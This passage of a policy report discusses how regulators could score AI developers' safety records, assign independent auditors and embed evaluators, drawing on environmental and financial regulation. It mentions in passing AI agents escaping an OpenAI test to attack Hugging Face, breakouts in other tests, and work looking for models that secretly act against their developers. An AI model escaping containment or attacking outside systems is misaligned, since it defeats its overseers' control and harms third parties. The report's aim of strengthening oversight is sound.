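| Quality of repair | Whether the failure returns when someone tries to reproduce it | Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 tests two weeks after X announced new limits |
| Accuracy of past statements | Errors that made the firm look better, and whether it corrected them unprompted | OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack gave the impression that its own monitoring had caught the intrusion |

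Regulators should not combine a developer's different failings into one grade, because they call for different kinds of supervision. A firm that discloses problems late needs strict deadlines and someone to check its logs, while a firm whose repairs fail needs to have them retested.

The regulator should also record how strong the evidence is for each entry. It should give full weight to official findings, a firm's own admissions, and outside tests that others have repeated. A complaint that no court has ruled on, such as California's against OpenAI, should prompt questions but not yet lower the firm's standing.

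### A score that doesn't punish disclosure

The simplest score gives a firm the same number of penalty points for every known incident, say 10. Suppose outsiders would discover 10 percent of the incidents a firm doesn't report. The firm then gets 10 points for reporting an incident, but only 1 point on average for hiding it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly warn that laws that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing those properties.

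The regulator can reverse the incentive by basing the points on who found the incident. A firm might get 2 points for an incident it finds, reports promptly and repairs, 25 for one it missed and an outsider found, and 40 for one it knew about and hid. With the same 10 percent chance of outside discovery, a firm would then get 2 points if it finds and reports an incident, but an average of 2.5 if it never looks and 4 if it hides the incident.

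The table applies both scores to the careful and careless firms from the earlier example of misleading incident counts.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Found and reported | 80 | 20 |
| Found and hidden | 0 | 40 |
| Never noticed by the firm | 20 | 240 |
| Unreported incidents that outsiders discover | 2 | 28 |
| Score at 10 points per known incident | 820 | 480 |
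| Score by who found it | 210 | 800 |

Only the second score ranks the careless firm below the other firm, and only if outsiders discover enough of the unreported incidents. If they found fewer than about 1.7 percent, the careless firm would score better again, because the regulator would be relying almost entirely on the firms' own reports.

Developers should lose more points for severe incidents, but the extra penalty for hiding an incident has to grow with its severity too. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a high fine for the violation itself leads firms to stop reporting. Because a report would also have obliged them to fix the fault, more faults go unrepaired.

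The score can also reward early reporting. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) studies harm caused by groups, where an authority gives more leniency to members who report earlier. Members then race to confess, which speeds up detection and strengthens deterrence. This approach would suit the breakouts linked to the testing contractor Irregular, since both the contractor and the developer knew something. If only the first to report got the full reduction, neither could safely wait for the other.

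The regulator also has to adjust for how thoroughly each developer searches for incidents. Suppose one developer reviews a random tenth of its agents' runs and finds 5 incidents, while another reviews all of its runs and finds 20. The first probably had about 50, so its record is worse if the two ran their agents equally often. Anthropic's July review found about two intrusions per 100,000 test runs. That rate would be more useful if other developers searched comparable runs in the same way and published their rates.

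### Rating the developer instead of the model

A safety record could be attributed to each model or to the company that makes them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover companies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They were writing about which companies a law should cover, but most of their reasons also apply to safety records.

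Some dangers don't come from any particular model. A company might let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews its risks. Models can also be dangerous in combination, for example if a capable agent lacks knowledge of biological weapons but can query a weaker model that has it. It is also hard to say when a developer has changed a model enough to make it a new one.

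The events of 2026 strengthen the case for attaching a safety record to the developer rather than the model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face episode ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If the record belonged to the model, the incident would count against a model that no customer will ever use. A developer could also clear its record by retiring a model. OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before Canada's privacy commissioners published their findings. The decision in June to let a hacking test continue despite an alert was a failure of OpenAI's procedures, which could fail in the same way with its next model.

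Others prefer to base scrutiny on the model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that the amount of computing power used in training correlates strongly with a model's abilities and is fairly easy to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that this link is weakening. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, and models now improve when given more processing time after training. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a definition based on dangerous capabilities that officials update as the technology changes.

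A developer could evade a spending threshold by splitting its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. But they have no good answer to what happens if cheaper models from smaller firms become dangerous too. A regulator needs to assess both the company and its models, because even a company with an excellent record can train a dangerous model. It should use the company's record to decide how much to trust the company's account, and test the model to decide which safeguards it needs.

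### Fairness, small numbers and politics

Closer scrutiny can perpetuate itself. If two firms each commit ten violations, and the regulator has a 50 percent chance of catching each one at the first firm and a 20 percent chance at the second, it will find about five at the first and two at the second. The first firm will seem to deserve its bad reputation, although the two behaved identically. To avoid this, the regulator should compare violations per inspection and base part of the record on checks it carries out equally often at every firm.

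New developers, by contrast, have clean records only because nobody has watched them. Even an official label of "compliant" can be very unreliable. Heyes cites a 1979 General Accounting Office estimate that only 3 percent of the air polluters that officials had classed as fully compliant really were. A new developer should start under moderate supervision and earn lighter treatment the same way as everyone else.

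Critics can also object that frontier developers and serious incidents are too few to tell bad management from bad luck. Suppose a careful firm has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident each year and a careless firm has a 40 percent chance. If the regulator initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless, a year with an incident raises the probability that it is careless from 50 to 67 percent. Starting from the same 50 percent, one clean year lowers that probability only to 43 percent, and three lower it to 30 percent.

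A firm's poor record may partly reflect bad luck, which is a strong objection to fining or banning the firm on its record alone, but a weaker one to inspecting it. An unnecessary inspection takes some of the firm's time but still gives the regulator better evidence, so officials can reasonably order one without being sure the firm is unsafe. They can also reduce the role of luck by including near misses and routine test results in the record, since these are more common than serious incidents.

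Political misuse is harder to prevent. A government could cite a poor record to punish a company whose executives criticised it, or overlook the failures of a favoured one. US officials may have had good reasons to restrict Anthropic's Mythos model in June, but a company in that position can show unfair treatment much more easily if published rules specify what triggers a restriction and how long it lasts. The regulator should publish its scoring rules before it uses them, give written reasons for each change in a firm's standing, and let the firm appeal. A proposal in Lawfare would create an industry body whose rules bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

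### Earning lighter treatment again

In Harrington's model, the firm complies under strict supervision only because it can earn release, so the regulator has to decide how hard release should be to earn. In the example above, one clean inspection was enough. If each clean inspection gives the firm only a one-in-five chance of release, it will need five on average. It will then be in the strict group, and therefore comply, two-thirds of the time. But if it needs more than about eight on average, release is too distant to be worth complying for, and the firm goes back to violating and paying fines. A firm that gives the next period a weight of only 0.6 does the same if it needs more than about two.

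The students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment behaved similarly. Compliance in the strict group was 63 percent when a clean inspection brought a 90 percent chance of release, and 19 percent when the chance was 10 percent.

Developers in a race are probably impatient, but two clean inspections are weak evidence that a firm has changed. The regulator can ease this conflict by inspecting more often, so that a firm can pass a convincing number of checks within months. When it tightens supervision, it should also give the firm written conditions for ending it. For a developer whose agents escaped from a test, the conditions might be:

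- The developer has repaired the cause, and testers chosen by the regulator have tried and failed to reproduce the escape.
- It has told every affected organisation and corrected any public statement that proved wrong.
- It has passed a fixed number of unannounced checks, including at least one during a large training run.
- It has reported any new incidents on time.

A minor new incident that the developer finds and reports promptly should not restart the count toward ending closer scrutiny. If it did, developers would be most tempted to hide incidents just before the scrutiny was due to end.

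The Clean Air Act offers a precedent for judging a repair by its results. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a toxic leak. The following year, the refinery paid double the usual fine for a minor release because of its status. It returned to normal supervision in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring. But investing did not guarantee a return to normal supervision. Among high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49 percent returned to full compliance and 25 percent remained high priority violators.

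Incidents should also count for less as they age. When Blundell and colleagues modelled how regulators treated plants with past violations, they got the best predictions by reducing each violation's weight by 10 percent per quarter. At that rate, a violation keeps 66 percent of its weight after one year and 43 percent after two. An AI regulator could start with a similar rate but apply it only to quarters in which it inspected the developer, so that the developer couldn't improve its record just by waiting.

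A permanent list of bad developers would be a mistake. Cason and Gangadharan discuss an earlier model with a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. Adding this group greatly reduces violations if inspectors never err. If they sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect them all constantly.

The regulator can relax supervision in stages, starting with the areas where the firm never had a problem. If the original failure returns, the firm should go straight back to strict supervision and have to pass more checks than it did the first time.

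## How can a regulator check a firm whose word it doubts?

A regulator can require an audit, but an auditor that the firm chooses and pays has a reason to report what the firm wants. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Auditors that the factories couldn't choose

In the state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this for about half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010:

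- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
- An independent technical agency repeated the measurements after a random 20 percent of visits, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The other plants kept the old system, under which 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so better auditors don't explain the result.

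Honest audits cost more than audits under the old system. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer account of the experiment, puts the average price under that system at about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $510. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing measurements. The reformed scheme paid 45,000 rupees per audit in its first year.

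The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody can say how much random assignment, central payment and rechecking each contributed. A regulator that copies only the central payment fund might see much less improvement. But the results are a strong reason not to let a distrusted firm choose and pay its auditor.

Rechecking is harder to apply to AI because there are so few audits. A Gujarat team could audit up to 15 plants, which meant 45 visits a year. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, the chance that none of the 45 is rechecked is 0.8⁴⁵, or less than 1 in 20,000. At the same rate, an AI auditor that completes two audits a year would have a 64 percent chance of no rechecks that year. An AI regulator should therefore recheck a fifth of the findings within every audit, for example by rerunning a fifth of the tests.

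### What each kind of check can see

Seven kinds of check are available, and they differ in access, independence and cost.

| Check | What the checker sees | Who appoints and pays | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Safety reports, internal records, written answers | Usually the developer | Weeks of specialists' time | The developer selects the records |
| Model testing | How the model behaves | The developer grants access; some testers take no fee | Days or weeks, plus computing | The model may behave differently elsewhere |
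| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, logs and staff | The developer invites them and pays some of them | A team for months | The developer sets the terms |
| Monitor | Whatever a court order or settlement covers | A court or agency appoints or approves; the firm pays | Can reach millions of dollars | Reports often stay secret |
| Skilled person review | Whatever the regulator asks about | The regulator appoints or approves; the firm usually pays | Depends on the questions | The reviewer may want later work from the firm |
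| Resident inspectors | Daily operations | The regulator employs them; fees on the industry can fund them | Permanent staff at every site | They can get used to bad practice |
| Staff channels | What employees notice | The law sets the rules; the firm or the state runs the channel | Low | Staff fear retaliation |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through an API and see a little non-public information. The second level takes at least months and adds unredacted safety documents, samples of training logs and interviews with staff. At the third, auditors stay for years, can examine the model's internal workings, and may investigate anything that worries them. The fourth consists of continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.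 A regulator that doubts a firm's honesty needs something close to the fourth level for its most important questions, because less intrusive audits rely partly on the firm's good faith.

A document audit can still expose weak reasoning. METR could read an unredacted version of an earlier report on Anthropic's models, put written questions to the company and interview staff. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk from automating AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. One problem, which METR could find without using a model, was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

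A developer can make a document audit very narrow. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its open models, OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations would be in scope, and METR needed its approval to publish the review. METR still produced 17 recommendations. A regulator should write the questions itself and demand an index of all relevant records, so the auditor can see what the firm has left out.

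Model testing relies less on the firm's paperwork, but the firm still controls how much time and access testers get. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had followed its own policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Because a model may behave differently in another setting, testing is most useful when the regulator has a specific claim to check, such as that a safeguard blocks a known attack.

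### Are evaluators inside the companies yet?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By early December, METR had a team working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started to get this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six people received office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

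OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will send six people for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

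The table compares the two arrangements whose public terms are most detailed. The details on Apollo come mostly from its own announcement, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI pre-approves staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
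| What the company can withhold | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Approval before publication | None | None for conclusions, but Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff tell it |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts excessive | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
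| In place by early December | Yes | Signed, but no start date was public in mid-November |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves each member of some teams and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing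 OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges the narrower scope.

Anthropic's terms are better, though METR's first major report shows how much the company can still keep from the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, based on work between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much more than the categories it announced on 15 October would cover. The work began before that announcement, so older terms may explain the difference. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

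The access produced a finding that was inconvenient for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to read the unredacted evidence on this kind of disagreement, but METR has no power to share it with regulators.

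Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator and stays whether or not the bank likes the findings, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because the company invited it.

METR doesn't accept payment for these evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access and computing. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

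The conflict of interest is more obvious at Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That is a sensible minimum, and a regulator could require it now for any evaluation it plans to rely on.

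Anthropic has also divided its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. When a developer cites an "independent evaluation", a regulator should ask what terms the evaluator worked under.

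### Checkers the firm can't send away

A monitor is an outsider who checks that a firm complies with a settlement or court order. In California's case against OpenAI, for example, the court could appoint one to verify any changes it orders to the company's testing. Firms often complain about the expense, as Apple did in 2013 when the monitor in its e-books case charged $1,100 an hour.

A monitor's findings can also stay secret. The bank HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 to avoid prosecution over money laundering, and in 2017 an appeals court ruled that the public had no right to see the monitor's report. If California obtains a monitor for OpenAI, the order should specify from the start which findings the monitor will publish.

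Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can act earlier, because it doesn't have to prove a violation first. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, it can require a report on a financial firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The authority decides what the report must cover, and it can appoint the reviewer itself or approve the firm's choice. The firm has to cooperate and normally pays for the report.

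This approach would work well for overseeing an AI developer with a doubtful record, because a regulator could order a review of one suspicious matter, such as whether OpenAI acts on its monitoring alerts, without examining the whole company. But the regulator should appoint the reviewer itself, because a firm that chooses its own reviewer recreates the problem in Gujarat. It should also decide beforehand what to publish. After a skilled person reviewed how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, the Financial Conduct Authority published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018.

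The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants. They can walk into the control room, watch maintenance and read the plant's records. The commission employs them and recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry, so no plant can dismiss an inspector it dislikes. The commission also limits how long inspectors stay at one plant, to stop them from getting too close to its managers.

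Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem if they don't look in the right place or don't understand what they see. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a large hole in the reactor's steel lid over several years, and workers found it only in 2002.

A resident inspector at an AI developer would need access to alerts, test schedules and incident discussions more than to a building. An inspector who received OpenAI's alert of 27 June could have asked who had approved letting the hacking test continue. The inspector might also have missed the alert's importance, but the regulator would have known about it two months before OpenAI published it.

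### Letting staff talk to the regulator

Employees can tell an auditor which records to ask for, and this costs almost nothing. A firm can discourage them just as cheaply.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals have made OpenAI harder to check, whatever the reason for them.

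US states protect whistleblowers unevenly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee who made the report every month, and summarise reports for directors every quarter. Employees can also call the state attorney general's hotline. In California, staff who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

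An internal channel gives directors an early warning, but it doesn't help a regulator if the directors are part of the problem. The regulator needs its own channel, staffed by people who understand AI, and should make clear that employees may speak privately to any evaluator it appoints, without their employer's approval. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes no similar provision.

### What Illinois and California will require

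Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the state's AI safety law and its own safety framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and have technical expertise in AI safety. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

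The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The access rules are good, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A ban on owning the developer's shares doesn't remove the auditor's interest in getting hired again next year. The audit standard is also fairly lenient. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, and much of the law refers to a framework that the developer wrote. Illinois has more than a year to improve this. The state could let its attorney general assign auditors from an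 approved list and recheck some of their findings.

On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until January 2028 to certify the organisations. California is building up a supply of auditors without requiring developers to use them, while Illinois has done the opposite.

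The White House Accord should bring in external auditors a year before Illinois does, but each company chooses its own auditor, which is the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### Turning a vague promise into a test

After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised Canada that it would get better at detecting banned users who return. That promise is almost impossible to break when it is written as "we will strengthen detection of repeat offenders". The table uses invented figures to illustrate how a regulator could rewrite it.

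| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of users banned for violent threats whom OpenAI detects within seven days of their return on a new account |
| Baseline | 40 percent, from a test before OpenAI changes its system |
| Sample | 200 test users who get banned and come back, half with the same device and half with a new device and phone number |
| Deadline | At least 70 percent (140 of the 200) within six months |
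| Independent tester | A group that the regulator chooses and pays from a fee on developers |
| Publication | The tester publishes the rate and the method within 30 days, without details that would help offenders |
| Consequence | OpenAI pays $5 million and faces a new test in 60 days; after a second failure, the regulator appoints a monitor at OpenAI's expense |

The tester opens 200 accounts, and a few people at OpenAI ban them without telling the detection team. The tester then returns with new accounts and counts how many OpenAI detects. The mix of easy and hard cases must be the same in both tests, or OpenAI could appear to improve only because the second set was easier.

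A larger sample makes it harder for a substandard company to pass by luck. Suppose OpenAI's real detection rate is only 60 percent. With 20 test users and a pass mark of 14, it would pass about a quarter of the time. With 200 users and a pass mark of 140, it would pass about once in 400 attempts. A company with a real rate of 75 percent would pass the larger test about 96 percent of the time, so the test is also fair to a company that meets the standard.

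OpenAI could reach the target by blocking anyone who looks slightly suspicious, so the promise also needs a limit on wrongful blocks. The tester could examine 300 real accounts that OpenAI blocked as returning offenders and allow no more than 15 mistakes. The privacy commissioner would approve the rules for examining the accounts.

The payment and the monitor require legal powers or a binding undertaking, but the other parts need only OpenAI's agreement.

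### Secrets, security and a shortage of auditors

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports.

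The concern is legitimate, and good auditors already take precautions. METR (2026) says that only the researchers on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's output, and that everyone at METR calls the model by an animal codename. But another person told Reuters that judging risk can require information a lab considers secret. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason to keep the information from rivals, but not from a regulator, which can read the full report under a legal duty of confidentiality.

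Outside access also creates security risks, as the incidents during tests by AISI and the contractor Irregular showed. A regulator can reduce them by holding testers to the same containment rules as developers, and by running the most dangerous tests at the developer's own site so nobody has to copy the model. That site isn't necessarily safe either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test.

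The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people can't review everything, but they can answer one precise question if the regulator chooses it and the developer has to hand over the evidence.

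Paying auditors more would also help. In Gujarat, many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't make a profit from accurate reports. If six AI developers each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, the fund would have 12 times the budget of the US government's AI testing center. The regulator could then hire from the same pool of specialists as the developers, and assign auditors at random even if only four or five teams were qualified.

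The last objection is that audits turn into a formality, as Facebook's privacy assessments seem to have done. A regulator can guard against this by testing the auditor. For example, it could mix the logs of 20 known incidents with thousands of ordinary ones and see how many of the incidents the auditor finds. It should not rehire an auditor that finds only five.

The regulator also has to act on what auditors find. Duflo and colleagues separately arranged for some plants in Gujarat to get about four government inspections a year instead of two. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.
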